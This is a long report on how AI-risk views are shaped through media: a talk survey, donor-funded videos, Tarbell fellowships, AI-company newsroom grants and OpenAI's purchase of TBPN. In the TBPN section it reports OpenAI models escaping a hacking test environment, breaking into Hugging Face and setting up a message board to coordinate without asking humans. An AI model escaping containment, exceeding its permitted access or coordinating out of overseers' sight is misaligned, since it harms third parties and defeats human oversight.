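*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience at Harvard believed before and after an event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the anonymous surveys that 89 of them completed both before and after.

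In both surveys, participants chose one of seven ranges for how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%.

That 20-point rise in the median overstates the change, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed from 73% to 85%.

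The talk appeared to influence newcomers most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might have decided they had known very little before, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are.

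The audience at the Harvard talk was unusual even before it began, since these people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. In 2023, researchers asked 1,321 AI specialists a similar question, but without the assumption that nobody would impede the companies, and the median answer was 5%.

Forty people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates would fall from 33% to 22%. Like the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, the survey had no control group, so part of the rise may come from people giving the answer the speaker wanted. Anonymous polling makes that less likely. The talk probably caused the rest of the rise, since little else could have changed people's answers within about an hour.

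The survey therefore shows only that some people who were already interested in AI risk reported more concern after hearing Soares and Kestin. It cannot show whether they still felt that way a month later, or how the talk would affect people who would never have attended. It also did not test the book itself. Soares had a stake in the result as the speaker, a co-author of the book and a co-author of the study.

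### Are donor-funded videos advertisements?

Donor-funded videos resemble advertising, because a donor pays for a video with a message they like and thousands of people watch it. But a donor, unlike an advertiser, may support a creator who was already saying the same thing.

Some creators seem to have believed in their message before anyone paid them to spread it. Trazzi had posted on TikTok for about 13 weeks by the time of the estimate, and a grant had covered only four of them. The grants that Abramovitch found for Miles cover three of his ten years on YouTube. Spartz spent $100,000 on his videos and worked on them for about a year.

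Donors still choose which creators to fund, and Abramovitch's formula makes the basis of that choice explicit. It would give a channel that urged companies to build AI as fast as possible a message weight of −1, however honest or well made its videos were. A donor who followed the formula would be paying for a message, as an advertiser does, even without editing the scripts. Newsrooms with donor-funded reporters face a similar problem, but their editors can turn down a story, whereas most YouTubers are their own editors.

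Trazzi pointed out that some podcasts also paid YouTube to promote their episodes. He gave the example of 20,000 views with only 50 likes, a ratio he put at 20 to 40 times below normal. He didn't object to paid promotion and thought it probably helped channels grow, but he argued that views bought this way are a poor measure of whether anybody cares. Abramovitch replied that his method already counted promotion as a cost. Chen thought more creators should perhaps buy ads, provided the ads reached equally good audiences at a reasonable price.

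Creators and donors disclose a good deal, though often where viewers are unlikely to look. Abramovitch found many of the grants in public records, and several creators gave him their costs when he asked. Trazzi said some creators were also open about paying for views. But the public records left out more than a quarter of the money Rational Animations received. Abramovitch traced about $3.2 million in grants to the channel from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, and the channel then told him it had received almost $4.4 million.

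Naming the funder on a video would help viewers more than listing the grant in a database. This also applies to videos by influencers whom the AI industry paid during the 2026 midterms.

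## Reporters paid by donors: the Tarbell fellowships

Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the YouTube videos, also helps pay for reporters at newspapers, magazines and television networks. The money passes through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022.

### How the fellowship works

Tarbell fellows train for three months and then work in a newsroom for nine, from September to May. According to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, applicants for the 2027–28 group will take a work test, then interview with Tarbell staff, and then with newsrooms. A newsroom can reject a candidate, but it chooses only among people who have passed Tarbell's screening.

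Tarbell pays fellows between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, get up to $135,000. Two years earlier the maximum stipend was $50,000. A fellow may stay in the newsroom for another year, and Tarbell has paid for some of these extensions.

People at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani (2025) that the host newsroom's editors supervise the fellows' work, though none would discuss it on the record (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, published by the news site Semafor). Crosson told Tani that Tarbell keeps a strict firewall and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles".

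In *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, a notice to readers interested in effective altruism, Tarbell said that ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It also said that people who want to reduce those risks had neglected journalism as a career. A year later, in *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, it described ideal applicants as "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. Tarbell says on its website that it does not judge applicants on ideological alignment. The 2026 wording fits that claim better, but the 2025 notice invited people with a particular view of AI to apply.

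The fellowship grew from seven people in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and Tarbell has since added larger programmes. In October 2026 it announced grants for whole newsrooms, new media ventures and series about AI (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). It aims to give away at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grant, of $480,000, is for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the public broadcaster NPR (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The podcast's hosts are Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who covered the extinction statement for The New York Times. NPR will get a separate $250,000.

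### Who funds Tarbell

Tarbell's largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave an early grant of $999,000 to Training for Good, which ran the fellowship at the time. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces the grant record, in which the donor files the money under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". That is the reason the record gives for the grant, though improving journalism may also have been part of the aim.

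The only available total comes from *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an article in the partisan newsletter Amuse on X that attacks Tarbell over its fellows' coverage of the chipmaker Nvidia. Citing a grant index at Manifund, it lists $999,000 in 2023, about $5.3 million across 2024 and 2025, and $16.8 million in February 2026, or $23.1 million in all. The 2023 figure matches the grant record. The 2026 figure, if correct, would help explain how Tarbell could promise $10 million later that year.

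Other donors have given less. In late 2025 Tarbell listed the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors of between $100,000 and $1 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists a grant programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten and some donors with no obvious tie to effective altruism, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation.

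Tarbell does not accept donations from the leading AI companies, but the people behind two of its main funders have invested in one of them, Anthropic. According to Amuse on X, Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led an early investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz of Coefficient Giving joined it. In 2025 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so these donors, who also hold a belief about AI risk, have had a financial interest in the companies that Tarbell's fellows write about.

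### The NBC News story

In autumn 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI was using legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. One of them was the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the institute helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

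Tani writes that OpenAI was frustrated "not with the reporting, but with who paid for it". OpenAI declined to comment to him. Other outlets also reported legal action of this kind. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, described two subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) that OpenAI served in August. One was addressed to Encode, a nonprofit that had sponsored SB 1047, and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, did not deny this and called the subpoenas routine fact-finding in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk.

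OpenAI demanded Calvin's communications with California lawmakers about SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin thought the company was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. These reports are about Encode, so they support only part of NBC's story, but they show that the subpoenas were real and that the dispute was over OpenAI's motive.

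The missing disclosure is harder to defend. NBC did not tell its first readers that a nonprofit in the story had given money to the organisation paying the reporter. They might have trusted the story anyway, but they should have had the chance to decide. Most people who read a news story probably do so in its first few days, so few of them would see a note added later. Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". That is a fair response to doubts about the story, but it does not explain why the note was missing.

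The added note could also lead readers to overestimate the institute's part. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $150,000 for Tarbell Grants, a separate programme for established journalists. The institute's money probably did not pay the NBC fellow's salary, though a grant for one programme can free a charity's other money for the rest. The grant was also less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving had given Tarbell by the end of 2025, if the totals in Amuse on X are right. The note would have been better if it had also named Coefficient Giving, which had funded both Tarbell and the Future of Life Institute.

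### The critics' case and the limits of a firewall

People who want faster AI development complain that newsrooms are accepting free labour from one side of a political argument. The Washington Examiner points out that NBC News took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. When an outlet cuts staff and a donor pays for its AI reporter, it keeps covering AI but covers other subjects less. The Verge and the Los Angeles Times treat their fellows much like junior employees.

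Tani thought that struggling newsrooms had found the offer hard to resist and that editors might want to think twice. His own employer had taken a fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on media ethics whom he asked about the arrangement declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

The host newsrooms have said little in public. Tani quotes an unnamed executive at one outlet that had worked with Tarbell, who thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the donor had no involvement in coverage decisions. She knows how a newsroom works with fellows because she used to be executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four of them, but she now speaks for the donor.

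Critics also object to what the fellows cover. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 group and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. But its examples include chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use, which are the kinds of stories that people who criticise talk of extinction have been asking for. The Examiner also didn't compare the fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters from the same months, who may have chosen much the same subjects.

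The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, another hostile piece, makes a better argument about Tarbell's grants for individual stories, which is that whoever chooses the proposals influences the news before the stories are written. A panel judges the proposals, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree.

Tarbell and its donors state preferences about subjects. The Future of Life Institute gave its money for reporting on "current & future harms from AI". Otoibhi's *Tarbell Center opens applications for journalism grants on AI reporting* lists the six areas in which Tarbell sought proposals for 2026: the leading AI companies, policy and politics, explanatory pieces, governments and militaries, jobs, and China. A story about AI finding a new drug could count as an explanatory piece, but it is not an obvious match.

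The Tarbell Center was franker in 2025, when it asked donors for money and named journalists' scepticism about large-scale risks from AI as one reason newsrooms would not cover the subject urgently enough. It wanted every major newsroom to have a team that understood those risks. Tarbell therefore chooses reporters for its fellowships while holding a view of what reporters should take seriously. A charity that funds health reporters might take a similar view of pandemics, and it might be right.

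The field is also small, so some people hold several roles in it. Creative Writing News lists Newton and Timothy B. Lee, the editor of Understanding AI, among the judges of the reporting grants. Tarbell had named Lee's publication and Newton's newsletter, Platformer, as hosts for its 2025 fellows, and the first of its new $10 million in grants will support Newton's podcast. A third judge, Shakeel Hashim, edits Transformer, which Tarbell publishes and Coefficient Giving mainly funds, as Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses. None of this proves that a judge favoured anyone, but a proposal to investigate Tarbell's own donors would have put these judges in an awkward position.

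Politico raised a similar worry about government in 2023, when it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service had funded fellows who worked on AI for Democratic senators. Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" that institute, so the same donor was helping to pay both people who advised on AI policy and people who reported on it.

An editorial firewall like Tarbell's can prevent a donor from ordering, softening or stopping a story, but it doesn't affect who gets the job. Fellows may also want Tarbell to pay for a second year, and editors may want another free reporter next autumn, so both have some reason to avoid annoying Tarbell even if nobody asks them to. A firewall is also a promise that outsiders cannot easily check, like the independence agreement that came with OpenAI's purchase of TBPN.

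The best available check is whether fellows publish things their funders would dislike. Tani found that some had written positively about AI and some had criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. This is evidence against the suspicion that fellows protect the donors' investments. A tough investigation of Coefficient Giving by a fellow would be stronger evidence.

A disclosure about the reporter's salary can also leave out who funds the experts quoted in the story. Amuse on X complains that two fellows at different outlets quoted the same think-tank expert, whose employer shares two funders with Tarbell. Both fellows may simply have chosen someone who knew the subject.

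### What AI companies give to newsrooms

AI companies also give money to news organisations, mostly for purposes other than reporting on AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* describes the companies' 2024 programme with the institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Five metropolitan news organisations each received $500,000 to employ an AI fellow for two years, and three more organisations were to follow. These fellows build software rather than report on AI. One project is a search tool for The Philadelphia Inquirer's archive, and another helps The Seattle Times sell advertising.

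Since 2023, OpenAI has also supported the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms. OpenAI renewed its support in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. Newsrooms used the first round for fundraising, translation, data analysis and tools for readers.

| Programme | Money | What it pays for | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell fellowship, 2027–28 | $75,000–$135,000 per fellow | Reporters who cover AI | Tarbell screens candidates; the newsroom edits |
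| Tarbell institutional grants, to end of 2027 | At least $10 million | Newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI | The work must focus on AI |
| OpenAI and the American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | AI products and workflows | The project gave direct grants to 31 newsrooms |
| OpenAI and Microsoft with Lenfest, 2024 | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | AI fellows who build tools and support the business | No licensing of articles |
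| OpenAI and the American Journalism Project, 2026 | $5 million, plus $3 million in credits, over two years | Shared tools and wider access to ChatGPT | More newsrooms to get direct grants |

Newsrooms can spend the credits only on the companies' own products, so the credits cost the companies less than their face value, and journalists learn to use those products. Excluding the credits, the three company programmes total $15 million, less than the $23.1 million that Coefficient Giving appears to have granted Tarbell. Donors therefore appear to have outspent the companies in this narrow category, which leaves out licensing deals, in which AI companies pay publishers to use their articles.

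OpenAI's head of intellectual property, Tom Rubin, told Axios that the partnerships served the company's mission and were not a commercial necessity. But OpenAI still has reasons to want good relations with journalists. The New York Times and eight other newspapers are suing it over copyright, and reporters are investigating its safety record. In September, OpenAI (2026) announced more than 400 free ChatGPT subscriptions for students and staff at two journalism schools, so future reporters will learn the trade using a product from a company they may have to cover.

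The published descriptions of these programmes contain no conditions on how newsrooms report on AI. If the companies' money affects coverage, it is probably because editors hesitate to offend a sponsor. That influence would be harder to detect than Tarbell's, because a story that nobody assigns has no byline or disclosure. Tarbell affects the choice of subject more directly, by paying people to report on AI.

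OpenAI's arrangement with Axios is more like Tarbell's. Since 2025, OpenAI has helped Axios open local news operations in several cities. Axios says it has editorial independence, as Tarbell's host newsrooms do, and it disclosed the deal at the end of its report on OpenAI's 2026 grant. NBC should have given its readers a similar note from the start. A newsroom can also have both kinds of sponsor. The Seattle Times takes money from the Lenfest programme and is listed as a Tarbell partner newsroom.

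### Comparing fellows with other reporters

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of Tarbell-funded stories with other reporters' work. The Washington Examiner reviewed only the fellows. Several fellows had interviewed Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-safety researcher, who wrote on Tarbell's fundraising page that they read the research, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist he had dealt with. But he knew only the stories he had been a source for, and he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time.

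For a proper comparison, researchers would collect every AI story that the host newsrooms published in the two years before and the two years after their first fellow arrived, along with AI stories from the same periods at similar newsrooms without a fellow. They would remove bylines and funding notes so that the people classifying the stories could not tell who had written them. For each story, they would record the subject, the tone, any mention of catastrophic risk, the experts quoted, those experts' funders and any later corrections.

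Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of AI stories mentioning catastrophic risk rose from 7% to 12% in newsrooms with fellows and from 7% to 9% in the others. The second rise shows roughly what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of having a fellow is:

(12 − 7) − (9 − 7) = 3 percentage points

Researchers would need to count the whole newsroom's AI stories as well as the fellow's. If staff reporters moved to other subjects when the fellow arrived, the newsroom might publish no more about AI than before.

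Newsrooms that want a fellow may already be planning more AI coverage, which would make the estimate too high. The fairest comparison is therefore with newsrooms that interviewed Tarbell's candidates but did not get a fellow. Tarbell could also share the names of applicants who reached the final interviews but were not chosen, if they agreed. If those applicants went on to write much the same stories elsewhere, the fellows' own views and interests would explain more of their coverage than Tarbell's training or money, though Tarbell would still have decided which applicants worked at NBC.

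Researchers could test the effect of OpenAI's money in a similar way. Under OpenAI's first deal with the American Journalism Project, 31 of the project's more than 50 newsrooms received direct grants, which leaves about 20 for comparison. Small local newsrooms seldom write about OpenAI itself, so the researchers would have to include stories about data centres, chatbots in schools and AI in local government. They would also have to work mainly with coverage from 2023 to 2026, because the project plans to extend direct grants to more of its newsrooms under the new deal.

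## OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), a live internet talk show about technology and business. Tarbell and the AI companies' newsroom programmes, by contrast, pay for work at outlets they don't own. TBPN's hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, are former start-up founders who bang a large gong when there is good news. The show runs for three hours every weekday.

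### The price and the purpose

OpenAI did not disclose what it paid for TBPN, but the Financial Times put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Every company is now a media company*. That is a lot for a small audience, which *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) estimates at about 70,000 viewers per show. If OpenAI paid $200 million, it spent about $2,900 per viewer. Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million in 2013, or about $560 for each of its roughly 450,000 weekday copies, before adjusting for inflation.

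TBPN's income does not explain the price either. The show expected about $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025. For 2026, Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* gives a target of $15 million, while Net Influencer gives a forecast of more than $30 million, though both cite The Wall Street Journal. The Journal also reported that the advertising business would wind down after the sale. In August, the description of TBPN's *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged* still named Ramp, Cisco and CrowdStrike as sponsors, but their contracts may not have expired yet.

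In a message to staff included in OpenAI's announcement (2026), Fidji Simo, the executive who led the deal, wrote that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us." She thought a company driving such a large technological shift had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about it. The Information reported that the purchase followed a series of public relations stumbles at OpenAI. In an NBC News poll that March, a majority of American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, according to KIOS's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026).

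Simo placed TBPN in OpenAI's strategy group under Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who became known for handling scandals for the Clinton administration. She also wanted Coogan and Hays to help with OpenAI's communications and marketing outside the show. By May, OpenAI was using the show to interest newsrooms in AI. That month, OpenAI Academy's *On the Air with AI* (2026) invited news organisations to a livestream about how TBPN used AI to fill three hours a day.

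OpenAI spent far more on TBPN than it has given to journalism. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls the company the leading corporate supporter of American journalism and counts $25 million in cash given to newsrooms over the last few years, excluding some significant one-off gifts. Even if TBPN cost only $100 million, that is four times the newsroom total.

### What the promise of independence covers

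Simo promised that TBPN would "continue to run their programming, choose their guests, and make their own editorial decisions" and said the agreement explicitly protected this. The table compares that promise with other decisions that can affect what the hosts say.

| Decision | OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|
| Which guests to invite | TBPN decides |
| Which topics to cover, and how | TBPN decides |
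| The hosts' pay and bonuses | Not mentioned |
| Hiring, dismissals and the budget | Not mentioned |
| Who replaces Coogan and Hays if they leave | Not mentioned |
| Who checks that OpenAI keeps the promise | Not mentioned |

Coogan also reassured viewers on the day of the sale, saying in TBPN's own recording, "We can say whatever we want because we're live." OpenAI cannot cut a sentence that viewers have already heard, but hosts can still censor themselves on a live show.

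Coogan also had a reason to be kind to OpenAI long before it employed him, and no contract could remove it. He told viewers that Sam Altman had invested in his first company in 2013 and later rescued one of its funding rounds with a five-minute phone call. The sale added a financial tie, and Hindustan Times joked that Altman's two favourite journalists were now two of his richest employees. If OpenAI paid the two hosts partly in shares, or if some of the money depends on their staying, they would lose money by damaging the company. The terms are secret, so viewers cannot tell whether either is true.

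Without advertising, the hosts would depend more on OpenAI, which alone would set the show's budget. TBPN's description of the sale-day episode lists 29 sponsors, including Google's Gemini, which competes with ChatGPT and was no longer listed by August. The hosts had reasons not to offend those companies, but the show could probably have survived losing any one of them.

The hosts' second job is harder to reconcile with the promise. A host who helps OpenAI plan a product launch can't easily then tell viewers that it went badly. He may also know things about the product that he has to keep confidential. Newspapers usually keep reporters out of the advertising department for these reasons.

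Lehane told Semafor that the commitment was part of the purchase agreement. As sellers, Coogan and Hays could presumably sue if OpenAI broke it, but they would be suing their employer. Viewers and guests have no such right, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the text.

CBS and CNN will have somewhat more protection than TBPN. KSAT's *CNN now has a new owner* (2026) reports that their owner, Skydance, settled with several states that had challenged its purchase of CNN's parent company. The settlement requires Skydance to set up a "News Editorial Independence Board" of five active or retired journalists within 180 days. This is a weak check, because Skydance's directors will choose the members, who will report to them. Still, the states could presumably go to court if Skydance ignored the settlement. No government has a comparable agreement with OpenAI about TBPN.

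In Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), Lehane argued that the show would be more effective the more independent people understood it to be. This gives OpenAI a real incentive not to interfere, but only in ways that viewers can detect, such as giving Altman an absurdly soft interview. It would not discourage OpenAI from keeping a critic off the show, because viewers would not notice that the critic had never been invited.

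### The Hugging Face episode

The best test of the promise so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The surviving 32-minute cut of TBPN's 22 July show, *AI Agents Hack Hugging Face, White House Promotes Science's Golden Age* (2026), leads with the break-in and spends about 15 minutes on it.

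Coogan named OpenAI at once. He read out advice from the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who thought OpenAI might have prevented the escape by first having its models look for weaknesses in its own systems. He also repeated the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused to help.

Coogan then argued with Tyler, a colleague on the show, about whether this was misalignment, meaning the models had pursued something their makers did not intend. Tyler thought it was "maybe" an example, but a weak one, since OpenAI had told the models to look for security holes. Coogan compared the models to cage fighters, who may punch their opponent but not the referee, and thought it reasonable to say they had gone too far. Coogan and Tyler both said they needed to see OpenAI's full instructions to the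 models to be sure. Coogan also disagreed with the investor Bill Gurley, who had mocked people for being impressed.

The segment was harsher than a press office would have been, but nobody in it appears to have reminded viewers that OpenAI owned the show. Many of them surely knew, though someone who came across a clip might not. Later in the same episode, Hays told viewers to look up a venture capitalist's investments before believing his opinions about AI. That is good advice, and it applies to Hays too. It would also have helped viewers a few seconds later, when Coogan remarked that two dominant technology companies would be much better than one, because OpenAI would expect to be one of the two.

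The hosts mostly treated regulation as a joke. They opened and closed with "Regulate Me", a song they had made with an AI music tool. In it, the head of an AI lab begs Washington to step in because his creation is too powerful for him. The song makes fun of Altman as much as of his rivals. It also makes the demand for regulation sound silly, though there was a serious case for regulation that day.

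Other outlets asked harder questions. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack and that AI executives were demanding more details. In August, Ezra Klein discussed the incident on his podcast with Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. In the exchange quoted by Fowler (2026) in *Fragments*, they dwelt on how the AI agents had set up a message board to coordinate with one another and never asked a human whether that was all right. Klein could draw on a month of further disclosures that were not available to Coogan on 22 July.

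The titles also differ. TBPN's title for 22 July attributed the break-in to "AI Agents" without naming OpenAI. In September, TWiT's *Raspberry Pi in the Sky* (2026), an episode of an independent technology podcast, advertised a discussion of "OpenAI's Security Fiasco". But TBPN named OpenAI in its title when it returned to the break-in on 6 August, so the July wording may mean nothing.

Independent commentators can also reach conclusions that suit OpenAI. Stratechery's *Hugging Face*, an index of articles from a technology newsletter, includes a piece that calls the Anthropic chief executive's proposal to slow frontier AI unrealistic. If Coogan said the same on TBPN, it might be because he believes it.

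### Comparing the show before and after the sale

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of TBPN's coverage before and after April 2026, and a single episode is no substitute for one. Such a study could usefully include the show's coverage of OpenAI's training pauses in August and September, because the hosts would have had to decide whether their owner was being careful or had lost control of its models.

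A comparison of the show before and after the sale would start from a low baseline of scrutiny. Futrelle describes the earlier interviews as "puffball", and the hosts never claimed to be reporters. TheWrap's *Why OpenAI Bought Tech Talk Show TBPN* notes that when companies offered the hosts exclusive stories, the hosts suggested The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times or Bloomberg instead. The public therefore lost no investigations of OpenAI when the company bought the show. A researcher would need to look for smaller changes, such as whether the hosts had become gentler with OpenAI than with Anthropic or Google.

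Axios doubted that OpenAI's competitors would still give interviews to TBPN once OpenAI owned it, and thought the show might end up interviewing mainly OpenAI's partners and investors. Before the sale, Anthropic's Alex Albert had come on to talk about a new version of Claude. TBPN publishes its guest lists, so someone could check the prediction in a few days by comparing guests from before and after the sale.

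### Going direct

Oreskovic (2026) reported the purchase in Fortune's technology newsletter under the headline "OpenAI goes direct". Companies spoke to the public through their own media long before the internet. General Electric sponsored a drama series hosted by Ronald Reagan in the 1950s, and Microsoft helped found the news channel MSNBC in 1996.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has pursued the idea most persistently. According to Futrelle, the firm courted reporters for several years after its founding in 2009, and The New Yorker published an admiring profile of its co-founder Marc Andreessen in 2015. Relations soured soon afterwards, when reporters asked critical questions about Zenefits, a start-up the firm had backed, and about the firm's own fund. The firm began hiring journalists to produce its own material. In 2021 it launched Future, an online magazine meant to compete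 with The New York Times for entrepreneurs' articles. The magazine lasted less than a year and a half.

Andreessen Horowitz went back to podcasts and blog posts, and now offers the start-ups it funds help with publicity. In 2024, the firm used its podcast to argue against SB 1047. The failure of Future suggests that a company can pay for articles more easily than it can attract readers. OpenAI avoided that problem by buying a show that already had viewers. Simo gave staff much the same reason, saying it made more sense to bring TBPN in than to try to recreate it.

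The podcast *All-In* gained its link to power through one of its hosts rather than through a purchase. David Sacks was also a top White House adviser on AI at the time of the TBPN deal. His government job made the show more important, as listeners could hear about AI policy from a man who was helping to make it, with his friends asking the questions. The New Indian Express describes the show as unabashedly right-wing and says it has attracted executives who avoid mainstream news coverage.

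Executives can also avoid reporters without owning a show, by appearing on podcasts. Lex Fridman, whose podcast draws millions, has interviewed Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis for two or three hours each. In January 2025, Zuckerberg spent three hours with Joe Rogan and defended Meta's decision to moderate less of what its users post. Long interviews let guests explain complicated positions in detail, which news reports seldom do. But the host may know too little about AI to notice a weak answer, or may go easy on guests so that they will come back.

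Long interviews carry risks for the guest as well. Hindustan Times cites the investor Peter Thiel, whose interest in the Antichrist attracted little notice until he went from writing about it to talking about it on podcasts.

### Podcasts that carry warnings

People who fear an AI catastrophe also get more time in this format than on television. Fridman interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for more than three hours in March 2023, and Ross Douthat gave Daniel Kokotajlo a full episode to explain *AI 2027*.

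Some shows exist mainly to warn about AI. On *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira argues that AI may soon kill everyone. He covered the Hugging Face break-in on 31 July along with similar incidents at Anthropic. At the top of the page for that episode, *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (Shapira, 2026), he asks readers for tax-deductible donations through Manifund, the website that also channels money to YouTubers who warn about AI. Shapira depends on people who want the warning spread, much as TBPN's hosts depend on a company that wants people to feel better about AI.

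Nobody seems to have counted podcast guests by their views on AI risk, so claims that executives or "doomers" dominate the format rest on impressions. Counting them would be hard because some guests fit both groups. Altman and Hassabis, for example, signed the extinction statement and also run companies that build frontier AI. A researcher would have to classify what each guest said in the episode, note whether the host challenged it, and weight it by the number of listeners, since Rogan's show reaches far more people than *Doom Debates*.

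### Insiders and the wider public

Lehane has been open about whom OpenAI wants to reach. In Semafor's *Is X downranking TBPN clips?* (2026), he calls the show's 70,000 viewers the "real center of Silicon Valley". In the NPR report that KIOS republished, Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, said that OpenAI was trying to control the conversation among technology insiders.

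Alex Kantrowitz, a former BuzzFeed reporter who hosts the *Big Technology Podcast*, considers the deal a mistake. He told The New Indian Express that under OpenAI "the network loses credibility and everything it says will be seen as OpenAI marketing". He also argued that TBPN's audience already favored AI, so the show could do little to make AI more popular with everyone else. Kantrowitz competes with TBPN for listeners. O'Mara, who doesn't, was also concerned, though less so, and called the purchase a "double edged sword" because viewers may take the show less seriously if they come to see it as a company mouthpiece.

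Kantrowitz is right about the general public. Even if all 70,000 viewers changed their minds about AI, the change would be too small to show up in a national poll. Lehane hopes to expand the audience, but a three-hour programme about funding rounds is unlikely to attract many people who are worried about their jobs.

His point about converted viewers is weaker for insiders, because people who love technology don't necessarily love OpenAI. Some of TBPN's viewers decide which company's models to build their products on, or where to work, and the investors among them would soon have to decide whether to buy shares in OpenAI, which was planning to go public. A friendly daily programme could help OpenAI a great deal in competing with Anthropic and Google for these people, even if it never reassured anybody about catastrophic risk.

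The industry is also less united than "converted" suggests. Sara Watson, a technology critic, told NPR that people had recently quit OpenAI and other AI companies over their worries, including a safety researcher at Anthropic who left to study poetry. OpenAI may want to reassure its own engineers as much as its customers.

The loss of credibility is harder to judge. The July episode suggests that Coogan, at least, understood that he had to criticise OpenAI when it deserved it. But viewers who discount everything he says about his employer will discount his fair comments too. Many may keep watching for the gossip and ignore the parts about OpenAI, so the show could keep its audience without persuading anyone. Finding out would require a survey of what regular viewers thought of OpenAI before and after the sale, and none seems to exist. There is also no sign that the show has affected any law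 on AI. TheWrap describes the hosts as actively avoiding politics, though their new boss, Lehane, works almost entirely in politics.

OpenAI does not fully control how many people see the show, because TBPN gets most of its audience on X. Elon Musk, who owns X, was suing OpenAI when it bought the show. Within three weeks of the purchase, fans suspected that X was showing TBPN's clips to fewer people. Semafor reported the suspicion without confirming it. When Semafor asked Lehane, he said he looked forward to reading its reporting on the subject.

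## X, the Washington Post and what ownership changes

Elon Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in October 2022. In March 2023 he registered his own AI company, xAI, and later that month signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. In January 2026 VentureBeat, quoted by PPC Land, described xAI as X's parent company. xAI now uses the name SpaceXAI and publishes the code for X's feed.

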